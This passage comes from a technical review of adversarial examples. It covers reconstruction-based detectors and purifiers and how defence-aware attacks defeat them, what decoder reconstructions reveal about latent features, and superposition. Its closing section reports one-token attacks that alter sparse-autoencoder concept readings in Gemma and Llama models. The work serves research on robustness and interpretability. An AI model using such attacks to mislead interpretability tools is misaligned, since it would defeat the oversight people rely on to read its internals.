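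### Drawing the predicted class and comparing it with the input

A defender who only wants to reject attacked images can build agreement into a separate generator. *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with a detector called ContraNet, introduced as the second layer of a larger defence. The first layer looks for the statistical noise that large perturbations leave, and ContraNet handles smaller perturbations.

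ContraNet leaves the classifier unchanged. A separate encoder encodes low-level features of the input, such as colour and texture, and a generator combines them with the predicted label to produce a new image. If the label is right, the new image should resemble the input. If an attack has made the classifier label a "vehicles over 3.5 tonnes" sign as "speed limit 80 km/h", the generator should produce a speed-limit sign, and the mismatch with the input reveals the attack.

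The reconstruction is conditioned on the class label, so we can learn little about the classifier from a match between the reconstructed image and the label. But the detector depends on that match, because a generator that ignored the label would reproduce the input, and the detector would miss the attack.

*What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) presents the fuller version, ContraNet, which compares the input with the generated picture using a learned distance and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images. The learned distance comes from a network trained on pictures generated from correct and incorrect labels. Another network is given only the generated picture and rejects it if it looks unrealistic, because a label that contradicts the image features tends to produce a poor picture. ContraNet flags the input if any of these checks fails.

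The next table gives the share of attacks that either failed to fool the classifier or were detected, with detection thresholds that wrongly flag at most 5% of clean images. The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. The table includes MagNet, the earlier defence with a separate autoencoder, for comparison.

| Images | Attack | ContraNet | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 90.6% | 74.1% |
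| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 89.5% | 82.8% |
| Traffic signs | PGD | 97.6% | 47.5% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | PGD | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 95.7% |

Giving the generator the predicted label seems to help most on traffic signs attacked with PGD. But the two systems differ in many other ways, including that ContraNet trains its learned distance on PGD examples.

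*MixDefense* argued that defence-aware attackers could not defeat its layers because no gradient passed through them. This argument is weak because attackers can approximate a missing gradient or do without one. Yang, Gao and colleagues make a better argument in their 2022 ContraNet paper. To match a picture of the predicted class, an attacked image must come to look like that class, and then it is no longer an adversarial example. They report that ContraNet outperforms earlier detectors under defence-aware attacks. They add on their project page that, as the perturbation budget grows, the images that escape detection come to resemble the target class.

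The argument is sound if the comparison measures resemblance as people see it. ContraNet's comparison relies partly on neural networks, which may also have adversarial examples. An attacker might find an image that still looks like a lorry sign to people but is close to a speed-limit sign by the learned distance.

### The record against defence-aware attacks

Many earlier defences came with a similar argument, that an informed attacker would have to do something impractical. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images do not actually distinguish them. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

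MagNet was an early defence based on reconstruction. It flags suspicious images and passes the rest through its autoencoder before classification. The table above shows that it can still do well against attackers who don't account for it. But Yang, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that later work bypassed most of the detectors in their comparison, and Yang and colleagues list autoencoder purification among the methods vulnerable to BPDA.

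The most systematic evidence comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined nine defences that adjust an image or a network when classifying. The reported accuracy was too high for all nine. The table shows the five defences closest to purification by reconstruction. All five were tested on CIFAR-10, the first with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and the others with 8/255.

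| What the defence does | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy re-measured | Same classifier without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects internal features to reduce their reconstruction error | about 50% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Changes the image until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0% |
| Changes the image to lower an attack detector's score | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
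| Changes the image to fit a representation learned without labels | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |

The last two defences started from adversarially trained classifiers and made them slightly less robust. An informed attacker could apparently use the repair step as an extra point of attack.

The paper that proposed the feature-correcting defence called a defence-aware attack infeasible, partly because the attack would have to drive all the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues showed that the attack only had to produce a wrong label after the corrections, whatever their size. ContraNet's argument deserves the same scrutiny, because an attacker only has to satisfy the detector's actual measurements, not the idea behind them.

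Some of the inflated figures arose because AutoAttack, the testing software, returns the original image by default when it fails to fool a classifier. Researchers who attacked a robust classifier and then passed the results to their defence were therefore testing the defence mostly on clean images.

Croce and colleagues' study does not cover Yang and colleagues' purifier, which appeared later. The most similar defence in the table is the second, which also improves the input step by step using an objective learned alongside the classifier. That defence fell to 3.7% when the attack used the intermediate images as well as the final one. Yang and colleagues' BPDA test treats the whole search as if it returned its input unchanged, an approximation that Croce and colleagues consider weaker for defences with many steps.

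BPDA assumes that each change to the purifier's input appears unchanged in its output. This approximation is particularly poor for a good purifier. A perfect one would turn every attacked version of an image back into the same clean image, so small changes to its input would not change its output. The 57.15% on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect an effective purifier, an attack with misleading gradients, or some of each, and is best read as an upper limit.

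Stronger tests have also lowered the measured robustness of purifiers based on diffusion models. These purifiers add noise to the input and then use the model to remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA overrates them because it assumes that purification leaves the image unchanged, while they alter even clean images substantially. Lee and Kim (2023) instead used a gradient designed for diffusion models. According to the figures that Yang and colleagues reproduce, this cut the accuracy of one leading diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 from 71.29% to 51.13%. Lee and Kim's own improved purifier scored 70.31% under AutoAttack and 56.88% under the stronger test.

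In 2026, researchers found the same kind of weakness in detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors rely on the assumption that a generator's autoencoder reconstructs the generator's own images better than real photographs, so they treat a low reconstruction error as a sign of a generated image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested attacks that raise the reconstruction error of generated images so that the detectors classify them as real.

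With changes of only 3/255 or 4/255 per pixel, three detectors did no better than chance at separating 300 generated images from 100 real ones. Attacks computed for one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used another. The researchers expect future detectors that rely on the same principle to have the same weakness.

This attacker has an easier task than one who faces a purifier or an error detector. By Lemma 1, it is hard to change a consistent classifier's label while keeping the reconstruction error low, whereas the 2026 attacks only had to raise the error. They are consistent with the lemma, and they show that a small change to an image can control its reconstruction error, at least in one direction. The same attack could cause false alarms in a detector that flags high errors.

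### Purification in 2026

Purification has no leaderboard comparable to the one for adversarially trained networks. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes randomised models and models that optimise during classification because its standard attacks can't test them reliably. The nearest comparison is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the leading adversarially trained model in Bunzel's review scores 75.28% and the purifiers described above score about 51% to 57% under defence-aware attacks. The networks and attacks differ, and the purifiers' scores are less reliable.

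Recent methods try to remove more of the perturbation without losing the object. *NADD* (2026) argues that diffusion purifiers are weak partly because they use low noise levels, which preserve the image but limit robustness against strong attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. Adversarial noise disrupts the relations between patches, so the method changes the input until the patches fit together again. *AMRM-Pure* also fine-tunes the system with a classification loss, and reports the best results so far on several benchmarks.

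Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, replace the input with generated images. They search the latent space of a fast image generator for images close to the input, keep the latent vectors within their usual distribution, and take a vote among the classifier's predictions on several of the results. Like analysis by synthesis, the method has no encoder for an attacker to exploit. On CIFAR-10, they report gains of up to 18.73 percentage points over earlier methods under PGD adapted to randomness, and 6.54 points under AutoAttack. An attack tailored to the method did not defeat it.

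*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) found that simple purifiers still fail once attackers know about them. It tested AI agents that read web pages on 60 attacked pages from online shops. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. These figures show how much a purifier's apparent robustness can depend on the attacker not knowing about it, but they don't measure what agreement contributes, because neither defence uses a decoder.

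## Whether agreement shows that latent features are meaningful

A classifier may be easy to fool and still describe images in terms that people would recognise. A decoder that turns the latent vector of an attacked 0 into a clear 6 seems to show this, because something in the vector must have led it to a 6. How much follows depends on what "meaningful" means. The word can stand for three different claims:

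- The latent vector carries class information, so someone who had only the vector could work out the class.
- Directions in latent space match properties that people recognise. Moving the vector one way might close a digit's loop or put clothes on a dog.
- The classifier uses those properties. Changing them in the image changes the label, and changing other things does not.

On clean data, toy Model A satisfies the first two claims but not the third. Its single latent number gives the class exactly, and changing it changes the class of the image the decoder produces. But the coordinate b is unrelated to the visible class, and the label is 20 times as sensitive to b as to the visible class.

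| Claim | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Class information | The vector specifies the predicted class well enough for the decoder to draw it | Whether the vector still holds the original class |
| Recognisable directions | The attack's path through latent space ends in a visible change of class | Whether single directions match single properties |
| Use by the classifier | The label and the picture respond to the same latent movement | Which properties of the input caused that movement |

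### The case for a space organised by class

In a jointly trained model without a mask, the decoder receives no label, so it must reconstruct a 6 from the latent vector alone. If the latent space were not organised by class, an attack would more often produce a smudge or a digit unrelated to the predicted label. A coherent 6 suggests that the vector has entered a region that represents 6s, at least for the decoder and the classification layer.

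Clean photographs give some independent support, because a classifier's uncertainty about them was also visible in a decoder's output. Bordes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen features and selected the photographs on which the classifiers were most and least confident. When the classifiers were most confident, the decoder produced only pictures of the same class as the original photograph. When they were least confident, it produced pictures that did not seem to belong to any single class.

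Moving the latent vector directly gives clearer evidence about directions. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encoded MNIST digits with a variational autoencoder that has 64 latent numbers. They then moved each vector in small steps, using a separate digit classifier f that looks at the decoded picture:

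z ← z + η · ∇_z f(D(z))

Here D is the decoder, η is the step size and f is the score for the desired class. The search can change the picture only in ways that the decoder can produce. In the paper's examples, it changed digits much as a person would with a pen. In one, the classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier chose 6. In others, a 4 became a 9 as its left prong curled over, and a 0 became an 8 as its middle narrowed.

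### What moved the latent vector

The attacked image still looks like a 0, but the encoder gives it a vector that decodes as a 6. This is evidence against the latent features being meaningful, because some of them must respond to things that people do not see. A latent number does not measure loops if it rises as much when someone adds a faint pattern of noise as when a loop closes.

Goldwasser and Hooker's search cannot reveal this problem, because it uses the encoder only to produce the starting vector. It shows what the decoder generates from each region of the latent space, but not which images the encoder maps there.

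The encoder and decoder can treat the same region differently even without an attacker. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) encoded images generated by the decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder, and the encoder did not reliably return the vectors that had produced them. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured MNIST digit, the image drifted. They explain that training controls the encoder only on the training images, so nothing makes it consistent on other images the decoder can generate.

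The label "the 6 region" may therefore describe only what the decoder produces from that region. Cemgil and colleagues trained their encoder to give each generated picture a vector close to the one that produced it. The resulting representations resisted attacks better on coloured digits and face portraits, without adversarial training. This suggests that the mismatch between encoder and decoder contributes to the vulnerability, and that training can reduce it.

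### A flawed boundary or a flawed embedding

Teterwak and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion. Their reconstructions of misclassified photographs were faithful, so they attributed the errors to "flawed decision boundaries rather than a semantically flawed embedding". They reasoned that if a network had really mistaken one object for another, the reconstruction should shift to the wrong class.

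However, the decoder worked from the logits. The only step after the logits is picking the largest, so there is no later learned boundary that could be misplaced. If an image of a husky gets a logit of 5.0 for "wolf" and 4.9 for "husky", the mistake is already in the embedding.

A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. The other 998 logits may still resemble those of a typical husky, and a decoder can use them even though the prediction does not. An experimenter could test this by training a new linear classifier on the frozen logits and counting how many of the original network's mistakes it corrects on new photographs. The new classifier should be simple, since a powerful one might recover the class from details that have no orderly relation to it.

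The inference also fits the robust network better than the ordinary one, whose reconstructions sometimes lost the original object under attack. Similarly, adding random noise with a variance of 0.55 to the logits changed the ordinary network's reconstructions much more than the robust network's, which people could still have grouped by original photograph.

Teterwak and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary training, which they say packs the logits of each class more tightly. Over ten classes, the average distance from a photograph's logits to its class average was 42.33 for the ordinary network and 43.78 for the robust one. This gap of about 3% is weak support for their explanation, because without the distances between classes, it is hard to judge from such a small gap how easily noise would turn one class into another.

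### Patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see

If encoders respond to things people do not see, those things could be accidents of training or real clues to the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many are real clues. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

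E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

E[ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that meets the first condition, whether or not people can see it.

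Their main experiment tests whether such features exist in real images:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the image "cat".
3. Store the altered image with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, and train a new classifier on the result.
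5. Test the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues' new classifier got 63.3% of clean test images right when they chose the targets at random, and 43.7% when they gave each class a fixed target (labeling all dogs "cat", for example). Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training on the original images gives 95.3%.

The second result, with fixed targets, is lower but more convincing. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of a visible feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. With random targets, the feature is initially unrelated to the assigned labels. The attack then raises its average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for those labelled "dog", and a new classifier could learn from this small difference.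 With fixed targets, images labelled "cat" are real dogs with a value of about −0.9, so a classifier that relied on the visible feature would get clean images wrong. The new classifier must therefore have relied mainly on the patterns that the attack had changed.

One critic suggested that the new classifier was merely copying the old one through its labels. The reply was that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's weights. Copying the old network's features would help on clean images only if those features predicted the class.

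The result does not cover every adversarial example. Another critic, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed attacks that do not transfer between networks, and a new classifier learns nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accept in their replies that such "bugs" exist alongside non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) classes these cases separately as adversarial bugs. The attack on Model A is also an adversarial bug, because b is always 0 in clean data and a classifier that relied on it would gain nothing.

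The same researchers showed that features can be predictive without producing a recognisable picture. They applied the feature-matching search described earlier to an ordinary network, starting from unrelated images, and the results again looked mostly like the starting images. They then trained a new classifier on many such images, giving each one the label of the image whose features it matched. The classifier did well on the clean test set but had almost no robustness. When they matched the features of a robust network instead, ordinary training produced a classifier that was both accurate and fairly robust.

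A decoder's images may explain a classifier's predictions poorly. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to give natural-looking results can hide the features that a classifier actually uses. When a decoder produces a tidy 6, the pattern that led the classifier to answer "6" may not appear in the image.

### More features than dimensions

A different account locates the problem in how networks store features. A network may represent more features than it has latent numbers by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the latent vector is

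h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

When there are more features than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so raising one feature slightly raises or lowers the apparent strength of others. This interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up across many features. If 40 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, and the attacker raises each of them by only 0.05, the target appears to rise by 40 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.4.

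Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy autoencoders that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. The models used more superposition when features were rarer. They then attacked each model with input changes of 10% of the average input norm, chosen to increase its reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip when the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

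They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the pair of models they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

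Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activations using only a few features at a time, on ResNet18 classifiers of varying robustness. The more robust the classifier, the better the sparse autoencoder reconstructed its activations at a given number of active features. They interpret this as less superposition, but they had no way to change superposition in ResNet18 and see whether its robustness changed.

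Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier whose correct answer is always known. Its inputs form several groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. An attack counts only if it changes the prediction without changing which group is largest. When the network had fewer latent numbers than classes, the most damaging change for moving an input from class j to class k was proportional to

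Wᵀ( v_k − v_j )

where the columns of W are the directions of the input features. The attack therefore changes every input whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes, including inputs that are evidence for neither. PGD found almost exactly this change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted one.

When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget tested. Flipping the label required making another group's sum larger, which also changed the correct answer. With seven classes in two dimensions, 18% of attacks transferred to a separately trained model when the inputs were independent, and 94% did when strong correlations pushed both models towards the same arrangement.

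Stevinson and colleagues then froze a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 and added a bottleneck that compressed its output to 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers before the final choice among ten classes. Clean accuracy was 54%, 67%, 76% and 81%, respectively. With narrower bottlenecks, the classifier kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under PGD, and attacks transferred more often. The experiment shows that superposition can make an image classifier easier to attack, but because the bottleneck was artificial, it doesn't show how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability superposition causes.

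Superposition is also not the only cause. The same researchers trained a network to add two numbers and output the remainder after division by a fixed number. It represented its inputs as waves in perpendicular directions, without superposition, and PGD could still fool it. In one case the attack needed a change with an ℓ2 norm of 0.17. The researchers built a similar attack with a norm of 0.22 by hand, using only the network's wave frequencies.

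These experiments weaken the argument that fragile features are meaningless. Every direction in the toy classifier represents a known class, and attacks succeed because the directions overlap. So a latent space can satisfy the second claim about meaning and still be easy to attack.

### What each account predicts a decoder will draw

None of these studies decoded attacked images from a classifier, so the predictions below are inferences from how each account works.

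| Account | Likely picture from an attacked 0 labelled 6 |
|---|---|
| Useful patterns that people cannot see | A 6 if the latent vector merges the pattern with the visible shape, but a 0 if it keeps them apart, as in toy Model B |
| Bugs | Often a smudge or a 0, but a 6 if the flaw lies in an encoder that the decoder shares |
| Superposition | A 6, or parts of one, if the overlap occurs at or before the layer that the decoder receives |

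Agreement is possible under all three accounts, so a reconstruction that looks like a 6 doesn't show which is correct. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could be adapted to distinguish them. Attacked images would be sorted by whether the reconstruction agreed with the prediction, and a new classifier would be trained on each group using the wrong labels. If agreement reflects useful patterns, the classifier trained on the group with agreement should be more accurate on clean images. The two groups would need similar attack confidence, since stronger attacks could increase both agreement and accuracy.

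### When the decoder supplies the picture

A convincing picture can come from a latent vector that contains very little information. The best-documented example is research on reconstructing images from brain scans. In these studies, people look at photographs in a scanner, one model translates their brain activity into image features, and a generator turns those features into a picture.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods that use diffusion models guided by text features. They shuffled the values at each measured point in the brain across images to remove all information about the photographs, then fed the shuffled data to one of the methods. As in that method's original study, they generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the best match. The selected pictures still looked convincing.

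Selecting the best of several attempts accounts for part of this. If a random picture has a 10% chance of resembling the target, the best of five has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The data set also made chance matches likely, because its photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test photographs came from the same groups as the training ones.

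Both methods did much worse on a data set designed to keep the training and test categories apart. They produced realistic scenes even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. Shirakawa and colleagues also left whole groups out of training. The features predicted from brain activity then often failed to identify the missing group even once, but still did better than chance at telling which of two test images was correct. A system can therefore score well on this common two-image test while missing the category.

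Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly classify brain activity into familiar categories and then invent an image to match. A linear model of the kind used for the translation step can only output weighted sums of the features in its training set:

predicted features = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

where each yᵢ is the feature vector of a training image and the weights mᵢ depend on the new brain activity. If the training images cover few categories, the predictions stay close to those categories whatever the person saw.

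A decoder that receives only the predicted class can still produce agreement by inventing an image of that class. Agreement is therefore evidence that the latent vector specifies the predicted class, which is the first claim about meaning, but it is not evidence that the vector describes a particular 6.

The decoder prior can even turn a vector with almost no class information into an image of a coherent object. Bordes and colleagues decoded the features of a self-supervised network after one pass through its training data, when the features recorded mainly colour and texture. The decoder produced images of vehicles from the features of a parrot, in similar colours. If a classifier had labelled that parrot a car, the decoded image would have matched that label.

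They also fitted a decoder to a ResNet-50 with random, untrained weights and generated pictures from its features. That network had learned nothing about objects, so its features had no learned meaning. But the decoder had learned from real photographs, and the random weights still let some image information through. Any resemblance in these pictures could come from either source, so pictures generated from a trained network's features have to be compared with them before they count as evidence of what that network learned.

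### When the label ignores what the picture shows

A perfect reconstruction can mislead in the opposite way. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built classifiers entirely from reversible steps, so the exact input image can be recovered from the final numbers. The classifier predicts using only the first of these numbers, the logits (one for each class). On ImageNet, its top prediction was wrong 29.5% of the time, about as often as a ResNet18's (30.4%).

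The researchers combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards:

new image = F⁻¹( logits of image 1, unused numbers of image 2 )

The new image looked like image 2. Because the network is reversible, the new image also had exactly the logits of image 1, and therefore the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. Jacobsen and colleagues could attach almost any visible content to any prediction. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet152 when they used gradient descent to match logits.

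Invariance-based adversarial examples are images changed so that people see a different class while the classifier's label stays the same. They show that the classifier ignores changes it should respond to. In the usual kind of adversarial example, the label changes while people still see the same class, which shows that the classifier also responds to changes it should ignore.

In a simpler test, the network had to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one in 100 dimensions. It made no errors, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one ignored, did not have this weakness in the region they examined, so the network did contain the information that the first classifier missed.

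Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which trains the logits to predict the label but does not require them to include every clue to the class. Once the logits contain enough to classify the training images, other clues can remain in the unused numbers. To fix this, they train a second classifier to find the class in those numbers and train the network to make that classifier fail.

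Their results seem to conflict with those of Teterwak and colleagues, who reconstructed detailed photographs from logits alone. Both can be right, because they tested different images. In natural photographs, the logits may vary with many visible details, and a decoder can learn those relationships. The logits need not depend on what is visible in an artificial image that breaks them. If an image of a toaster produced the same logits as a photograph of a dog, a decoder that received only the logits would reconstruct the dog. The reconstruction would agree with the prediction, even though neither matched what a person would see.

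### Tests that go beyond looking

The simplest control for the decoder prior is to shuffle each latent number separately across attacked images, decode the results, and count how often each picture shows the class predicted for the image whose latent numbers were replaced. Any matches that remain come from chance and the decoder prior. A randomly initialised encoder does not isolate the decoder prior, because it preserves some image information. However, fitting a decoder to it in the same way and comparing its reconstructions with the original ones shows how much of the picture depends on what the original encoder learned.

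*BrainBits* (2024) uses a bottleneck test that passes only a limited amount of the brain signal to the image generator and measures how reconstruction quality changes. A small fraction of the data was enough to produce images that seemed faithful. Applied to a classifier, the test would show whether agreement requires most of the latent vector or only enough of it to identify the class.

The criterion of success matters as much as the control. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) compares two criteria for judging brain reconstructions. The diffusion model makes genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic. But when the task is to pick the right image out of 100, a genuine reconstruction succeeds about 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%. Identifying which of ten digits a picture shows is a much easier test. A harder one would check whether the reconstruction of an attacked image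 matches that image's own stroke width, slant or position.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose combining several existing controls that give the decoder no real signal. They also compare published results for five decoders on images that people had seen or only imagined. Scores were 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined images, and the ranking of the methods changed. Likewise, the decoder that reconstructs clean images best may not be the most reliable for attacked images.

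Fitting several decoders to the same features helps show whether what appears in a reconstruction comes from the features or the decoder. Teterwak and colleagues decoded the same robust logits with an older method and with their own. A rabbit that was a blur with the older method was recognisable with theirs, so the blur had come from the decoder. If decoders with different designs and training images all reconstruct a 6 from the same attacked vector, the features are the more likely source of the 6. Decoders trained on the same data can still share a bias, so at least one should be trained on a different mix of classes.

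Editing latent features tests their meaning more directly than reconstructing images does. Bordes and colleagues found the features that were most often active among the nearest neighbours of an image of a clothed dog and set them to zero. The decoder then generated various clothes without a dog. When they instead replaced those features with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, the decoder generated that dog wearing clothes. This supports the claim that some groups of features match recognisable properties, but they did not record what a classifier predicted from the edited features.

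A fuller test would follow the label and the picture together. Let d be the average movement that attacks cause when they turn a 0 into a 6. The experimenter would start from a clean 0 and decode

zₜ = z + t · d

for values of t from 0 to 1, recording at each step the classifier's label and the digit that a judge sees. If the label flips at t = 0.3 and the picture at t = 0.9, the classifier and the decoder agree at the end of the path but respond differently along most of it. Movements of the same length in random directions would show whether d is special. Removing the component along d from attacked vectors would show whether both the label and the picture return to 0.

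That experiment leaves out the encoder, so it cannot establish the third claim. The experimenter would also have to edit the images, for example by gradually bending a 0 into a 6 with visible strokes, and measure how far the latent vector moves along d per unit of pixel change. If an invisible perturbation moves the vector much further than a visible edit of the same size, then moving along d produces a recognisable change in the decoded image, but the encoder is responding to something other than that visible change.

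### Concept readings in language models

The same gap between a readable description and its cause appears in language models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to turn a model's internal activations into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and label many of these numbers with a concept, such as a topic or a tone. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how easily the numbers change when an attack replaces or adds only one token (a word or part of a word) in the text.

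The experiments covered three open language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. In the main experiment, on the larger Gemma model, one token could nearly double the overlap between a text's active concepts and those of an unrelated text. In attacks that aimed only to change which concepts were active, one token left as little as 20% to 30% of the original concepts active. The attacker could also switch most of the individual concepts tested on or off. Attempts to activate the least active concepts failed, probably because some of the autoencoder's features never activate.

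Ordinary edits had a smaller effect. Replacing a word with a synonym removed roughly 30% of the active concepts on average, but never switched a selected concept on or off.

To find out whether the language model itself had changed, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect one broad property of each text, such as harmfulness or a positive tone. After the attacks, the classifiers missed that property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several cases no more often. This is nearly the reverse of agreement on digits, because the attack changes the readable description while a classifier working from the language model's activations usually gives the same answer.

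The comparison is limited because a single token can change the meaning of a ten-token sentence, whereas the attacks on images don't change the visible class. The simple classifiers also tested only one broad property of each text, so the model's activations may have changed in finer ways that the sparse autoencoder correctly captured.
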